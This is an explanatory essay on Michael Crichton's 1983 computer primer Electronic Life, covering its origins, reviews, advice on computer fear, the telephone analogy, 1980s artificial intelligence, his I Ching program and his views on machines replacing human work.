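# Michael Crichton's Electronic Life (1983) and what it says about computers and artificial intelligence

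## What is Electronic Life, and why did a novelist write it?

*Electronic Life: How to Think About Computers* is a short nonfiction book by Michael Crichton (1942–2008), the American novelist and film director who wrote *The Andromeda Strain*. Knopf published it in 1983 for readers about to encounter a computer for the first time at home or at work. Crichton arranged its brief essays alphabetically, from "Afraid of Computers" to "Zenith". He added a beginner's guide to the Apple II, a popular small computer of the day, a "Grouchy Glossary", and a couple of programs for readers to type in and run.

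*Electronic Life* contains little engineering. Kirkus Reviews noted approvingly that Crichton does not tell the reader how computers work or how to fix them. Many entries give practical advice, on what to buy or how often to copy a disk. Others are closer to newspaper columns and rest more on Crichton's own experience than on research.

The entry on microprocessors, the chips that do a small computer's calculating, is subtitled "or how I flunked biostatistics at Harvard". Crichton recalls that in 1967 Harvard Medical School required every student to take a statistics course, and the final exam had them work out square roots by hand. He set up the formulas but refused to do the arithmetic, since every laboratory had a desk-top calculator. Those machines weighed more than thirty pounds, but he predicted that within a decade a calculator would be the size of a cigarette pack and sell for a hundred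 dollars. His instructor gave him a D and a sarcastic note in red pencil. Texas Instruments, Crichton adds, sold the first pocket calculators in 1971. The story is mostly about how fast machines shrink and how a teacher insisted on a skill that would soon be unnecessary, and it says little about the chip itself.

The hardcover cost about $13 and has 209 pages, the last three of them a bibliography. Open Library's catalogue page *Electronic life* (2009) also lists editions from Heinemann in 1983 and Arrow in 1984. Ballantine's American paperback cost $3.95. Author Wars' *Electronic Life*, a bibliographic record, lists it at 266 pages and notes that it added a program section for the Commodore 64, a cheaper rival of the Apple. A program for one make of computer often would not run on another, because each make had its own programming dialect and its own way of drawing and making sounds. The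 paperback's copyright page is dated September 1983, though 1984 seems more likely for a revised edition.

### The machines of 1983

Large organisations had used computers since the 1950s. Most North Americans had dealt with the results, such as an airline ticket or a utility bill, but hardly any had touched a computer. *Becoming the Universal Machine* (Morrison, 2004), a study of how 1980s culture pictured the computer, describes the small group of employees who ran these systems as a "priesthood", a nickname of the time that reflected the awe around them. University students and hobbyists also used the machines from the late 1950s on, but the people in charge considered this a waste of expensive computer time.

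A personal computer is a small machine that one person owns and runs, unlike a large shared computer run by specialists. Hobbyists built an industry around personal computers in the second half of the 1970s. Businesses took little notice until August 1981, when IBM, the dominant maker of large computers, released its own. Morrison argues that IBM's advertising, with its "Little Tramp" character, helped spread personal computers beyond industry and hobbyists to people with no technical background.

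In January 1983, Time magazine named the computer "Machine of the Year" in place of its usual "Man of the Year". One of its writers recalled that people had once seen computers as "distant, ominous abstractions, like Big Brother" (quoted in the Computer History Museum's *Timeline of Computer History*). Time's cover story, *The Computer Moves In*, reported that some two dozen firms had sold 724,000 personal computers for $1.8 billion in 1980. For 1982, it gave an estimate of 2.8 million machines from more than a hundred firms, for $4.9 billion. Those figures put the average price at about $1,750, down from nearly $2,500 two years before. By some estimates, people used more than half of their home computers mainly to play games.

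It was less clear what else personal computers were for. Otto Friedrich (1983) opened the story with an advertisement in which Apple asked, in mock irritation, what a personal computer could do, and then gave a hundred answers, including diagnosing a sick poodle and testing beer recipes. Apple had probably not found a single use that was convincing by itself. Publishers had meanwhile seen the demand for explanation. There were already so many introductions to microcomputers that Nicita and Petrusha (1983) wrote a guide to them, *The Reader's Guide*, with model stock lists for shops of three sizes.

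The new owner of one of these machines soon encountered BASIC, a simple programming language that came with most home computers. A BASIC program is a list of numbered instructions that the machine carries out in order. In one two-line program, 10 PRINT "HELLO" puts the word on the screen and 20 GOTO 10 sends the machine back to the first line, so it keeps printing until somebody stops it. Magazines and books printed longer programs for readers to type in, and a single mistyped command could stop the program. In a later essay, *Computers and human evolution*, Crichton (1984) writes of "that pedantic little box that keeps saying SYNTAX ERROR over and over".

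Owners also learned about RAM, or random access memory, the working memory that a computer uses while it runs. Makers measured it in K, and each K held about a thousand characters. In his entry on the subject, Crichton writes that the earliest small machines had 4K, that most now came with at least 16K, and that many users were unhappy with less than 64K, enough for perhaps ten thousand words of plain text. He says that running a disk drive may take 10K and a language interpreter (the program that translates BASIC for the machine) another 10K, while a page of graphics may need 8K and an animation 16K. A 64K machine doing all of these at once would have 20K left.

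### How the notes became a book

Crichton explains in his preface that he had no book in mind at first. Friends who had just bought home computers were "staring with horror at their new acquisitions", and he would help them get started and leave a few pages of notes behind. Because he wrote the notes on a word processor, it was easy to add to them each time. The friends told him what he had left out, and the notes grew. (The word processor had a part in the finished text too: according to Kirkus Reviews, he had it hunt through the manuscript for the word "software", which he despised, and delete nearly every instance.)

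The friends gave him the idea that beginners lacked "an attitude to take toward this new kind of machine", which most manuals did not supply. This is why the subtitle refers to how to think about computers, not just how to use them.

His film work pushed him the same way. He had begun to develop programs for planning film productions, in a business that, by his account, had used no computers. He bought hardware, supervised programmers and assured suspicious specialists that they would not lose their jobs. He writes that the programs were easy to use and could save a studio millions of dollars, but that visitors were too anxious near a terminal to see this. Then in June 1982 he went to the International Design Conference in Aspen, Colorado, and watched members of another profession struggle with what computers meant for them. Crichton again blamed attitude. Ignorance of the machinery was a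 poor explanation, because the designers had money, training and good reasons to learn. He ends the preface by hoping that, having written the book, he can finally stop talking about the subject.

Crichton may seem an odd person to have written *Electronic Life*, because readers in 1983 knew him for stories about machines that go wrong. *The Terminal Man* (1972) is a novel about a man with a computer in his brain, and in the film *Westworld* (1973), which Crichton wrote and directed, Yul Brynner plays a robot gunfighter that runs amok. The Chicago Tribune joked in an October 1983 headline about Crichton exorcising "the computer demons he bore". Crichton told the magazine Micro Discovery that year that in fiction, access to computers had been a distant notion, a matter for specialists who presumably knew what they were doing. Now the machines were cheap and everyone would use them, he said,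 and this called for "a balanced attitude". He added that he had written the book as much to suggest problems with computers as to encourage people to use them. So he did not see it as a recantation, and he was responding mainly to a change in who would be using computers.

### What he knew about computers

Crichton had a medical degree and was not a computer scientist, but he had learned about computers by using them. According to *Spotlight on Michael Crichton's Technological Developments*, a page of his statements collected by his estate, he started as a Harvard undergraduate, when he used a computer to analyse data for his senior thesis on the racial history of ancient Egypt. He prepared the punch cards, whose holes carried the instructions, but the rules of the time did not let him touch the machine. He used computers for research again at Harvard Medical School and at the Salk Institute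 in California, then had little access to them for years as a full-time writer. He faked the "computer-generated" diagrams in *The Andromeda Strain* (1969) on an electric typewriter by rolling the paper back and forth.

In the late 1970s Crichton bought an Olivetti word processor, a machine that only handled text, and wrote the novel *Congo* on it. He recalled that his publishers were suspicious of such a clean typescript. He then got an Apple II. Staples (1985), in *Michael Crichton*, an interview for the magazine Creative Computing, reports that he meant to use it for writing at home but gave up on that. Instead, he used it to teach himself BASIC, because he had hired programmers to build his film-budgeting system and felt he should understand their problems.

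The system seems to have been a serious piece of work. Drawing up a film's budget from a script was slow, and a change of location or a larger crew meant doing much of it again. For *Runaway*, a film Crichton directed in 1984, his team had budgeted a shoot in Canada when the studio asked what Los Angeles would cost. The studio's staff took nine working days to answer; Crichton told Staples that his program would have taken about a minute. He had a commercial interest in the comparison, since by then he was selling the program to other companies as Filmtrack. Better evidence is the Technical Achievement Award that the film academy gave him and two colleagues, Jack C. Smith and Emil Safier, in 1995 for showing that small computers could do this job.

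He also published programs. In March 1983, *Creative Computing* printed his BASIC program for consulting the I Ching, the Chinese book of divination. *Electronic Life*, which came out some months later, included a similar program. *From Congo to Amazon* (Maher, 2013), a history of Crichton's work in computer games, mentions two more of his programs. One tried to identify people by how they typed, and the other drew pictures in the style of the abstract painter Josef Albers. Maher calls the listings fairly intricate and considers Crichton much more than a dabbler.

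The largest of these projects was *Amazon*, an adventure game in which the player searches the South American jungle for a lost city. Crichton said in a February 1985 interview with *Compute!* that he started it in 1982. The work took eighteen months, and the game went on sale in 1984, although in about 1999 he recalled its release as 1982. He was therefore designing it while he wrote *Electronic Life*. He programmed the titles and sound effects himself in BASIC, and Stephen Warady, a professional programmer, rewrote them in machine code, which ran much faster. The game began as a version of *Congo*, until the publisher discovered that Crichton had already sold those rights to Hollywood. The setting then changed from the Congo to the Amazon, and a gorilla who used sign language became a talking parrot. Maher cites reports of as many as 100,000 copies sold.

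Most of this record comes from Crichton, often from interviews he gave to promote a film or a game. His accounts differ on dates but agree on the general picture. He told Staples that he did not consider himself an expert programmer. When he wrote the book, he had only a few years' more experience with computers than his readers, so he could still remember what had baffled him.

### What the reviewers thought

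Kirkus Reviews gave the book a star, its mark for titles of special merit, and called it "a useful compendium" for people who had so far resisted computers. The reviewer liked both the jokes and the advice, and saw the underlying message about the limits of machines as comforting. Christopher Lehmann-Haupt reviewed the book in the New York Times on 16 September 1983. This was unusual attention for a computer primer, presumably due to Crichton's fame. The Christian Science Monitor ran a brief notice in November, *Don't be afraid*, whose reviewer found the tone tongue in cheek and the guidelines practical.

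Crichton's name influenced ordinary readers too. In January 1984, someone on a mailing list for users of Unix, an operating system popular in universities, asked for an introductory book. Martin (1984), in *Introductory book sought*, replied that he had glanced through *Electronic Life* on the new nonfiction shelf of the St. Louis Public Library. He could not review it, but if this was the Crichton who wrote *The Andromeda Strain*, "it should be at least readable".

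Praise from a technical reviewer came later. Jerry Pournelle, a science-fiction writer whose monthly column in Byte (1985) covered the hardware and programs he had been trying, made the paperback his book of the month in June 1985. He wrote that it contained a good deal of "useful information, philosophy, and common sense", and recommended it to "almost anyone". He thought even experienced hackers, which then meant keen programmers, would find parts of it interesting and could keep it to lend to beginners. The recommendation was only a short paragraph near the end of a long column, but Pournelle's readers knew computers well enough to recognize if a novelist was bluffing. He was also recommending a buyer's primer nearly two years after it first came out, when the computers on sale had already changed.

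## How does the book answer people who are afraid of computers?

*Electronic Life* opens with an entry called "Afraid of Computers (everybody is)". The title is itself a partial answer, because readers who learn that everybody is afraid have less reason to be embarrassed. The last of the alphabetical entries, "Zenith: The Final Days of Man Before the Machines Take Over?", raises the very different fear that machines will end human rule. Advice that helps people who are nervous about using a computer may be useless against that fear.

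### What people were afraid of

By 1983, magazines had been reporting on "computerphobia" for several years. According to Discover's retrospective *Look Back*, the magazine's writer John Leo found a large number of "computerphobes" among Americans in December 1980. They feared that computers would destroy privacy and eliminate jobs, and that a technical error might start a third world war. According to *When people feared computers* (LaFrance, 2015), Charles Rubin's 1983 cover story in the magazine Personal Computing distinguished more personal fears of breaking the computer, losing power, looking stupid and lacking control.

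Senior managers seem to have worried most about their standing. Time's *Computers*, a report on "terminal phobia" from the early 1980s, describes a chief executive in Florida who made his staff retype computer printouts on plain white paper before he would look at them. Kerry Orr of the computer maker Control Data said that most executives were intimidated by a keyboard and were rarely honest enough to admit it. Taylor, who wrote the report, cites psychologists who thought that people who had built their careers on personality and leadership might fear for their authority when a machine handled figures so well. The First National Bank in Boston let its managers take a computer home for the weekend, where nobody could see them searching for keys.

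It is hard to tell how common this fear was. *Oh, Those Dreaded Computers* (1984), a brief item in the magazine Hi-Res, reports an estimate by Abraham Kandel, who chaired the computer science department at Florida State University, that about 30 percent of adults had "cyberphobia". Kandel was also arguing for courses to combat it, so his estimate deserves some caution. Many people were probably both worried and hopeful. The 1,019 registered voters Time polled in December 1982 saw dangers of unemployment and dehumanization, but 67 percent also thought that computers would eventually raise living standards, and 68 percent that they would improve their children's education.

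The word "phobia" is open to objection. Sanvitale (2019), in *Fear of Falling Behind and the Medicalization of Computer Attitudes*, argues that American researchers turned a social disagreement into a personal ailment. Student protesters at Berkeley in the 1960s had used punch cards as a symbol of a standardized society, and Sanvitale says that they objected to a particular vision of technology and were not afraid of the machines. In the 1980s, psychologists counted agreement with questionnaire statements such as "Computers are dehumanizing to society" as a sign of a negative attitude, and from 1985 to 1988 the US Department of Education paid for a Computerphobia Reduction Program. Crichton thought everybody had the fear and did not treat it as an illness, but he largely shared the researchers' assumption that the user's attitude should change.

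### Crichton's practical advice

Crichton's simplest reply is that a computer is "only a machine". The Christian Science Monitor quoted the phrase along with some of his advice, which was to plunge in with beginners' equipment, learn the jargon, and buy a monitor with an on/off switch. The switch saves the user from pulling out the plug after each session, and it also makes it obvious that the user is in charge. Rubin gave his readers much the same reminder. Crichton repeated the message in publicity. The library record for *Michael Crichton in an interview with Marvin Scott* (1983), a three-minute news interview, describes him as trying to "defuse" the common fear of computers.

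He also told readers to keep a notebook of their mistakes. This is good advice for using a machine that responds to a mistyped command with SYNTAX ERROR, because the same slip will produce the same message tomorrow, and a beginner who has written down the fix can use it again. Kirkus Reviews reports that he also told readers always to copy their disks, in case they or the computer accidentally destroyed something. A second copy lets them recover what they lost, which probably addresses the fear of breaking things better than reassurance does.

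According to Kirkus, Crichton assured readers who felt stupid that they need not feel guilty about failing to understand machine code (the numeric instructions that a chip carries out) or the electronics inside the case. He advised them on handling "smart-ass kids" who could work the new machine at once. He also included an entry on computer widows, wives whose husbands were absorbed in their computers. His own solution was to let his wife use his computer from the start, and he ended up buying two.

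Crichton also suggests playing games to get comfortable with computers. He calls the computer "the most compelling toy ever invented" and tells parents not to worry about their children's games, which are "a way of making friends with the machine". Mistakes matter less in a game, where a beginner who hits the wrong key loses a spaceship rather than what may be an evening's work on the household accounts. In *From Congo to Amazon*, Maher praises *Electronic Life* for its "spirited defense" of computers as tools for entertainment and creativity. A reviewer who returned to the book in 2002 for Slashdot, a technology news site, could not see Tomb Raider 3 that way.

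Crichton also told people that they did not need a computer. When Micro Discovery asked him in 1983 whether the average person needed one, he replied "You probably don't", any more than you need a television or a microwave oven. By 1985, when people told him they had no use for a computer, he answered "Right. You don't." He told Staples that he was tired of trying to talk them into it.

But Crichton was only half serious in giving this permission. In the passage the Monitor quotes from the book, he says of the television that "you almost certainly have one". He also warns, according to the same review, that anyone who refuses to learn will be the only person on the block still living in the horse-and-buggy age. He told Staples that everyone would eventually have a computer at home for communication, just as they had a telephone. So he was telling people they could wait, although he advised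 anyone who had decided to buy not to hold out for a better model, because he had wasted a year that way himself. Office workers had less choice. The Slashdot reviewer recalled that people who would happily have avoided computers all their lives were hearing that one would soon be on their desk.

### The telephone argument

Crichton's most developed reply to fear of computers is the history of the telephone. Early telephones, he writes, had no dials. A caller picked up the receiver, waited for an operator and told her the number. For a long-distance call, operators in different cities arranged the route among themselves. By the 1940s there were too few operators for the switchboards, and forecasts suggested that the system would eventually need more women than there were in America. The telephone company introduced the dial, with automatic switches behind it, which Crichton says solved the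 shortage "by making everyone into his own operator".

Crichton argues that the telephone dial was nearly everyone's first direct encounter with a computing machine. It accepted only numbers, in a fixed order, and the telephone responded to exactly what the caller dialled, with no friendly operator to catch mistakes. People grumbled at first, then came to prefer dialling because it was faster and completely private. Eventually the few calls that still required an operator, such as those overseas, began to irritate them, and they saw it as a flaw that they could not make the connection themselves.

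The grumbling about dial telephones is easy to document. In the spring of 1930, the US Senate passed a resolution ordering their removal from its offices within 30 days. It complained that senators now had "to perform the duties of telephone operators", the same point Crichton made half a century later. His dates are less reliable. According to Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, AT&T began replacing operators with mechanical switches in the late 1910s, using a technology from the 1880s, and had done so in more than half of the American network by 1940.

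The telephone analogy supports the modest conclusion that people can get used to a machine's strict rules and may come to prefer them to dealing with a person. Anyone who could dial a number had already done something like what BASIC demanded. Kandel made a similar comparison in 1984, when he said that people early in the century had been afraid of telephoning. But the telephone did one thing, in the same way every time, so callers' experience is poor evidence about a machine whose abilities keep growing. Crichton also chose an example that he knew had turned out well. Callers had little choice, since the telephone company changed the equipment and they had to follow. Leo gave a bleaker account of the same process in 1980, when he predicted that everyone would accept computers "because there is no alternative".

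Crichton tells the story from the caller's side, where a labour shortage disappears and nobody loses anything, and leaves out what happened to the operators. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) studied the effect on young women, for whom this had been one of the most common jobs in the country. Automation eliminated most of the positions, but later generations of young women were about as likely to have work as before, because clerical and service jobs grew. Using census records, Feigenbaum and Gross found that women who were already operators were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work a decade later. Crichton had promised film-production specialists that they would keep their jobs, but they could reasonably have compared themselves to the operators. A year after the book, Crichton wrote that some of the discomfort had "nothing to do with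 losing a job" and concerned what human beings are.

### The case against computer literacy

Parents also worried that their children would fall behind. Computer literacy was the 1980s idea that everyone, especially schoolchildren, must learn how computers work and how to program them. According to Sanvitale, the 1983 government report *A Nation at Risk* warned that American children were getting too little education in technology, and it helped bring computers into schools on a large scale. *Beyond Computer Literacy* (D'Ignazio, 1983) cites a national survey by Johns Hopkins University which found that teaching programming was the main use of computers in most secondary schools, ahead of arithmetic and language drills.

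By Maher's account, Crichton thought the campaign was absurd and rejected the claim that every child had to be able to program in BASIC to have any hope of success later. Maher calls this "real wisdom" but gives Crichton's conclusion without his reasoning. The conclusion fits the rest of the book. If adults need not feel guilty about not knowing how the machine works inside, it is hard to see why a ten-year-old's future should depend on knowing it. Crichton's story about his D in biostatistics has the same moral.

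Crichton included programs in the book and told Staples, "I like hacking." He asked why people applauded Steven Spielberg for having no interest in life except films but disapproved of someone who felt that way about computers. He objected only to making such an enthusiasm compulsory and then frightening parents with the consequences of refusal.

Some educators wanted a broader definition of computer literacy. The College Board quotes Harold Howe II, a former US Commissioner of Education, who wrote in the summer of 1983 that it involved more than "the capacity to tinker with the machine". He said people also needed a sense of the problems that came with the technology. Crichton could probably have accepted that definition, since he was trying to teach adults much the same thing.

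### The frightening stories

Crichton gave this calm advice after making his name with stories about disasters. Phipps (2014), in *The technophobic fantasies of early Michael Crichton*, finds a pattern in his early films, which show off a technology, then show how it might go wrong, and leave a few resourceful people to overcome it. Crichton was still making films about dangerous technology around the time he wrote *Electronic Life*. In *Looker* (1981), a company makes digital copies of the models in its commercials, then kills the real people. In *Runaway* (1984), a policeman tracks down malfunctioning household robots. Phipps nevertheless thinks "technophobe" is too simple a label, because Crichton was so clearly fascinated by the machines. *The Terminal Man* may also support this view, since the character who believes machines will overtake the world is a disturbed patient.

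In the February 1985 interview with *Compute!*, Crichton said that everyone remembered Yul Brynner's robot running amok in *Westworld*, but he thought the film was at least as much about a scene in which people discuss whether to shut down the resort. They "just didn't think it was really going to happen". He described technology as something people make, "a manifestation of how we think", and rejected the picture of it as an attacker firing arrows at a circle of covered wagons. If people think egotistically or foolishly, he said, they will get nuclear winters and cars that won't brake, because "people didn't design them right".

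This makes the films and the primer consistent, and it explains how Crichton could intend the book partly as a warning. In both, the trouble starts with whoever builds the machine or decides to keep it running. That can comfort someone who is nervous of an Apple II, but it is much less comforting to someone worried about an employer or an army, because Crichton attributes the danger to the machine's makers and owners rather than to the machine. He also thought the stakes were high. *Spotlight on Michael Crichton’s Technological Developments* quotes his 1983 prediction that "these powerful devices" would change every part of human life, from the government of whole societies to people's private affairs.

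The off switch has the same limitation. The owner of a home computer can turn it off, but most of the fears on Leo's list concerned other people's computers. The managers in *Westworld* control the power but hesitate to cut it. When they do, the robots keep running on their remaining charge, and the staff suffocate behind doors that will no longer open.

The film also complicates his remark about design, because one of the supervisors says that other computers designed some of the robots and that nobody knows exactly how they work. That makes it harder to blame people for a bad design, though they are still responsible for opening a resort full of machines they did not understand. Crichton could tell the owner of an Apple II not to feel guilty about such ignorance, but he could hardly have told the resort's managers that.

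## What does the book say computers can and cannot do?

The title of the last entry is a question about whether these are the final days of man before the machines take over, and Crichton's answer seems to have been no. Kirkus Reviews reports that he "emphatically" calls computers stupid machines. He grants that they may become "super-smart", but holds that people will "remain supreme", along with non-rational skills such as a surgeon's "touch". This is a reviewer's summary and may compress a longer argument. Its three claims need different evidence, and the claim that computers may become super-smart is in some tension with the claim that they are stupid.

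### Stupid machines that may become super-smart

The book supports the charge that computers are stupid, at least in the sense that they take instructions literally. The dial telephone and BASIC both follow the user's input exactly, regardless of what the user meant. A machine can be stupid in this sense and still do its job very well, as the desk-top calculators at Harvard did when computing square roots.

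According to the Slashdot reviewer, Crichton warned that home computers could be slow even at arithmetic, pausing noticeably over a calculation with ten decimal numbers. In the entry on RAM, he describes people who type a text and get irritated waiting for the machine to check the spelling and then print. He says they forget that the whole procedure is many times faster than anything they could do before.

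Crichton had also met this literalness in adventure games, where the player types commands to move through a story. In Compute!'s *Reflections Of A New Designer*, the February 1985 interview, he complained of games that kept him outside a door "until you said exactly the right words". He blamed the "debugger's mentality" of their programmers. So some of the stupidity came from the programmers, and a better designer could reduce it.

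Crichton may have meant that all computers are stupid because they follow instructions without understanding them. Even a super-smart computer would then count as stupid, whatever it could do. Or he may have meant only the computers of 1983, in which case his claim is no reassurance about better ones built later.

The philosopher John Searle famously argued that no program understands anything. Bolter (1984) summarizes the argument in *Artificial Intelligence*, an essay in the journal Daedalus. Searle imagines a program that reads stories in Chinese and answers questions about them sensibly by applying rules one at a time, and he says the computer running it still does not understand Chinese. Even if he is right, someone who earned a living by answering such questions would have reason to worry, because the program can answer them too. Any reassurance must therefore come mostly from the claim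 about human supremacy.

### Artificial intelligence in 1983

The leading form of applied artificial intelligence in 1983 was the expert system, a program that reasons from rules collected from human specialists. Chace (1984), a professor of English, explains how people built one in *Intelligence, Artificial and Otherwise*, a talk to Stanford alumni. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed experts about how they reached their judgments and turned the answers into a large set of connected rules, the knowledge base. A separate program, the inference engine, searched the knowledge base for rules that fitted a new case. Given a patient's symptoms, the system might diagnose a kind of emphysema. Bolter describes similar systems that used hundreds or thousands of rules of thumb to suggest where to look for oil or to identify organic compounds.

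Outside such narrow fields, progress was slow. Computers could beat any amateur at chess, but Bolter thought it would be a long time before a home computer could reliably summarize the New York Times. He also said that no current program could do more than "parody" achievements such as understanding speech or steering a car using a television camera, though many people believed computers could already do these things.

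The promoters expected much more. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, and the science writer Pamela McCorduck described a Japanese project to build computers that could reason and understand language. They urged America to start its own and imagined a robot companion for old people that never tired of hearing the same stories. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, attacked their book in *The New York Review of Books*. He recalled that in 1958 two founders of the field, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, had announced machines "that think, that learn and that create" and expected them to handle the full range of human problems in the "visible future". Twenty-five years later, Weizenbaum still considered that ambition absurd.

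Knowledge engineers and humanists disagreed in particular about intuition. Knowledge engineers thought an expert's feel for a problem was knowledge the expert had not yet put into words, and that patient interviewing could extract it. Chace cites the young owner of a knowledge-engineering company, who wanted to preserve the judgment of the person everybody in an organization calls for advice, in case that person "quits, dies or retires". The humanists thought interviews would miss something essential. Christianity Today's *If a machine learns to think, what will it have in mind?* says that Weizenbaum wanted to join reason with intuition and feeling, and describes McCorduck as the field's "head cheerleader". Chace argued that human thought belongs to bodies that get tired and die, and asked whom a knowledge engineer would interview about death. Chess also seemed to support the humanists. Another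 reviewer in The New York Review of Books credited grandmasters' victories over computers to their "special gifts of intuition".

Crichton's example of the surgeon puts him on the humanists' side, and it works well against expert systems. A surgeon can tell an interviewer which operation suits which patient, but would find it much harder to say how firmly to pull on a piece of tissue, and a rule that nobody can state cannot go into the knowledge base. This objection applies only to machines that rely on stated rules. A machine that learned the skill by practice, or from thousands of recorded examples, would not need the surgeon to explain it. To show that touch will "remain supreme", Crichton needed a reason that covers every method, and Kirkus reports none.

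### The fortune-telling program

Kirkus thought "Soothsayer", the book's I Ching program, best revealed the book's philosophy. Crichton's earlier magazine program is probably a fair guide to "Soothsayer". *Predicting the Future* (Crichton, 1983), the article that accompanied the magazine program, explains how that program worked and why he thought a computer could consult an oracle.

The person asking a question tosses three coins six times. Heads count 2 and tails 3, so each toss totals 6, 7, 8 or 9. An odd total gives an unbroken line and an even total gives a broken one. The six lines, stacked from the bottom up, form a figure called a hexagram. A total of 6 or 9 also marks a line as "changing", which means it turns into its opposite and produces a second hexagram to consult.

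Three coins can fall in eight equally likely ways. One is all heads, one is all tails, three have two heads and a tail, and three have two tails and a head. In an older method, which purists prefer, the questioner repeatedly divides and counts a bundle of yarrow stalks, which gives different odds.

| Total | Line | Three coins | Yarrow stalks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Broken, changing | 1/8 | 1/16 |
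| 7 | Unbroken, fixed | 3/8 | 5/16 |
| 8 | Broken, fixed | 3/8 | 7/16 |
| 9 | Unbroken, changing | 1/8 | 3/16 |

Each line is as likely to be broken as unbroken, so six lines give 2^6 = 64 equally likely hexagrams. Each line has a 3/4 chance of staying fixed, so the chance that all six stay fixed, leaving the reader with a single hexagram, is (3/4)^6, or about 18 percent.

Both of those results are the same for yarrow stalks, but with the stalks an unbroken line is three times as likely to change as a broken one, so the figure after the changes tends to have more broken lines. It consists entirely of broken lines about 6 percent of the time ((5/8)^6), compared with under 2 percent for coins. A believer could reasonably care about this difference, and the computer would follow either set of odds equally well. If a careless programmer made all four totals equally likely, nothing on the screen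 would look wrong, even though half the lines would change on average and only one cast in 64 would have no changing lines.

Crichton's program let people toss real coins and type in the totals, or press any six keys and have the computer do the casting. It then drew the hexagram and looked up its number and name. For the lookup, it split the hexagram into two halves of three lines, reduced each half to a number from 1 to 8, and found the pair in a table. Crichton says that three unbroken lines might reach the program as any of seven combinations, such as 999 or 797, which it had to treat as the same. There are eight, since each line can be a 7 or a 9, and his list leaves out 799. If he made the same mistake in the program, the computer would have followed it exactly, which is the kind of stupidity he had in mind.

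The program does not interpret the result, and Crichton refers readers to the Book of Changes for the meaning. He calculated that the standard translation has about 2,700 words on each hexagram, or nearly 173,000 in all, about seventeen times what a 64K computer could hold. He offered extra lines of code for anyone who wanted to type in a summary of up to 510 characters per hexagram, but thought this unwise. The program also has no loop for another try, because most users believe that one should not consult the I Ching too often.

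For its own casts, a home computer used "random" numbers produced by a fixed rule, with each number calculated from the one before. For example, a simple rule might multiply by 5, add 3 and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. Starting from 1, it gives 8, 11, 10, 5, 12 and so on. The numbers look jumbled, but the same start always gives the same list, so programmers needed an unpredictable starting point. Compute! (1983) explained that a Timex/Sinclair computer could use the length of time since it was switched on. The Apple had no clock, but it ran a rapid counter while waiting for a key press, and a program could start from whatever number the counter had reached.

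Crichton expected purists to find casting the I Ching by computer "a chilling perversion of ancient beliefs". He replied that nobody agrees on why the I Ching works, so a computer might cast it as well as anything else. He suggested that the unconscious mind might know how the coins will fall before the hand throws them, and that it might equally sense the state of the Apple's circuits and choose when to press the key. He also mentioned a more radical idea, that the unconscious controls the coins or the electrons. Even on its own terms, the first suggestion requires the timing of the keypress to affect the result. It did if the program used the counter, but not if the program simply took the next number from a list that the rule had already fixed.

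Crichton called these speculations "fun and intriguing", and said he wrote the program partly out of laziness, because he found looking things up tedious. But he was at least partly serious. In the same article he calls the I Ching "a powerful tool", and Maher, in *From Congo to Amazon*, connects the program with a serious interest in mysticism. Not knowing how an oracle works is a weak argument, though, because it gives no more reason to expect a computer to succeed than to fail.

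Crichton could have made a simpler defence. If the I Ching is valuable for what a person makes of an ambiguous text, the source of the hexagram hardly matters, and a computer choosing at random will do as well as coins. This defence would not satisfy anyone who wants a forecast, but it would fit the view Kirkus attributes to the book, because the computer does the bookkeeping and the person supplies the meaning. Crichton did not separate the two roles so sharply, however. He wrote that the I Ching, with its broken and unbroken lines, "treats reality the same way a computer does", so he also saw his favourite example of a non-rational practice as a kind of binary code.

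The book's other program is "Mystery Writer". Kirkus gives only the name, which suggests that it assembles a detective story. A simple program of this kind would choose at random among names and phrases the programmer supplied, and any suspense would again come from people.

### Porters, donkeys and X-rays

Crichton wrote about the division of work between people and machines again a year after the book. His essay *Computers and human evolution*, which contains the complaint about SYNTAX ERROR, appeared in the November 1984 issue of *Creative Computing*. It was one of several short pieces by computing figures under the heading "Pioneers speak out", and the issue's cover lists him with Bill Gates and John Kemeny, a co-inventor of BASIC. The essay is more ambitious than anything Kirkus reports from *Electronic Life*.

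Crichton begins with Nepal, where a traveller could hire either a man or a donkey to carry about sixty pounds over the mountain trails for about two dollars a day. He says Westerners find this competition shocking, but humans were the only beasts of burden until people tamed animals some 7,000 years ago. Animals then took over the carrying, and people "ceased to define themselves as creatures that carried loads". Nobody today, he argues, would sympathize with a Neolithic man who wanted to stop the change.

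Crichton says people start to argue when "machine" is substituted for "animal", partly because machines have been replacing human work for only a couple of centuries and partly because they now take over skilled and intellectual tasks. His example is a machine that reads X-rays as well as a trained physician, "and perhaps better". It is available at two in the morning when someone arrives with a broken leg, and the patient may guiltily prefer it to the radiologist "who is now out of a job". Crichton accepts that this loss hurts more than losing the work of carrying, because reading an X-ray "is not a brutish task".

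Crichton nevertheless ends hopefully. Writers took up computers eagerly to avoid retyping. He thinks other people buy them without a clear purpose because they sense that computers can free them from being "intellectual beasts of burden". He also says the computer presents us with "a parody of our own rational sides". A computer that displays the same message after every mistake is perfectly rational and maddening, and he hopes the frustration will make people think of "other ways to be".

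The X-ray machine was probably an exaggeration in 1984, and Crichton names no system. That summer, Bolter described computer vision researchers who were still trying to get programs to identify geometrical figures in a television picture, a much simpler task than finding a fracture. But the argument does not depend on the date, because if such a machine was coming, readers still needed to know what would be left for them to do.

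The comparison with animals fails here because donkeys took over only one kind of work. In 7,000 years they have not learned to plan routes or negotiate fees, so the people who gave up carrying could move to work that donkeys couldn't do. A machine that keeps gaining skills could take over that work too. Crichton says that people do physical labour today only when a job is "too complex to assign to an animal". If the same rule applies to machines, people keep only the work that is too complex for a machine, and the amount of that work shrinks each time machines improve.

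His own examples conflict. The writers were freed from drudgery because they gave up retyping and kept the writing, but the radiologist lost the part of the job that took years of training. Calling both of these liberation means treating reading an X-ray as drudgery, and Crichton has just denied that it is. The two dollars a day should also have worried him. A porter who competes with a donkey can hardly charge much more than the donkey costs, and a radiologist competing with a cheap machine would face the same limit.

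Chace had seen the difficulty in April 1984. He observed that researchers in artificial intelligence treat any skill declared uniquely human as their next project, and he quoted Douglas Hofstadter's joke that "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". He expected machines to manage even some of the things he was sure they could not do. He still reserved judging a painting or a piece of music for people, but his own argument might lead a reader to doubt that this would last, and the same doubt applies to the surgeon's touch.

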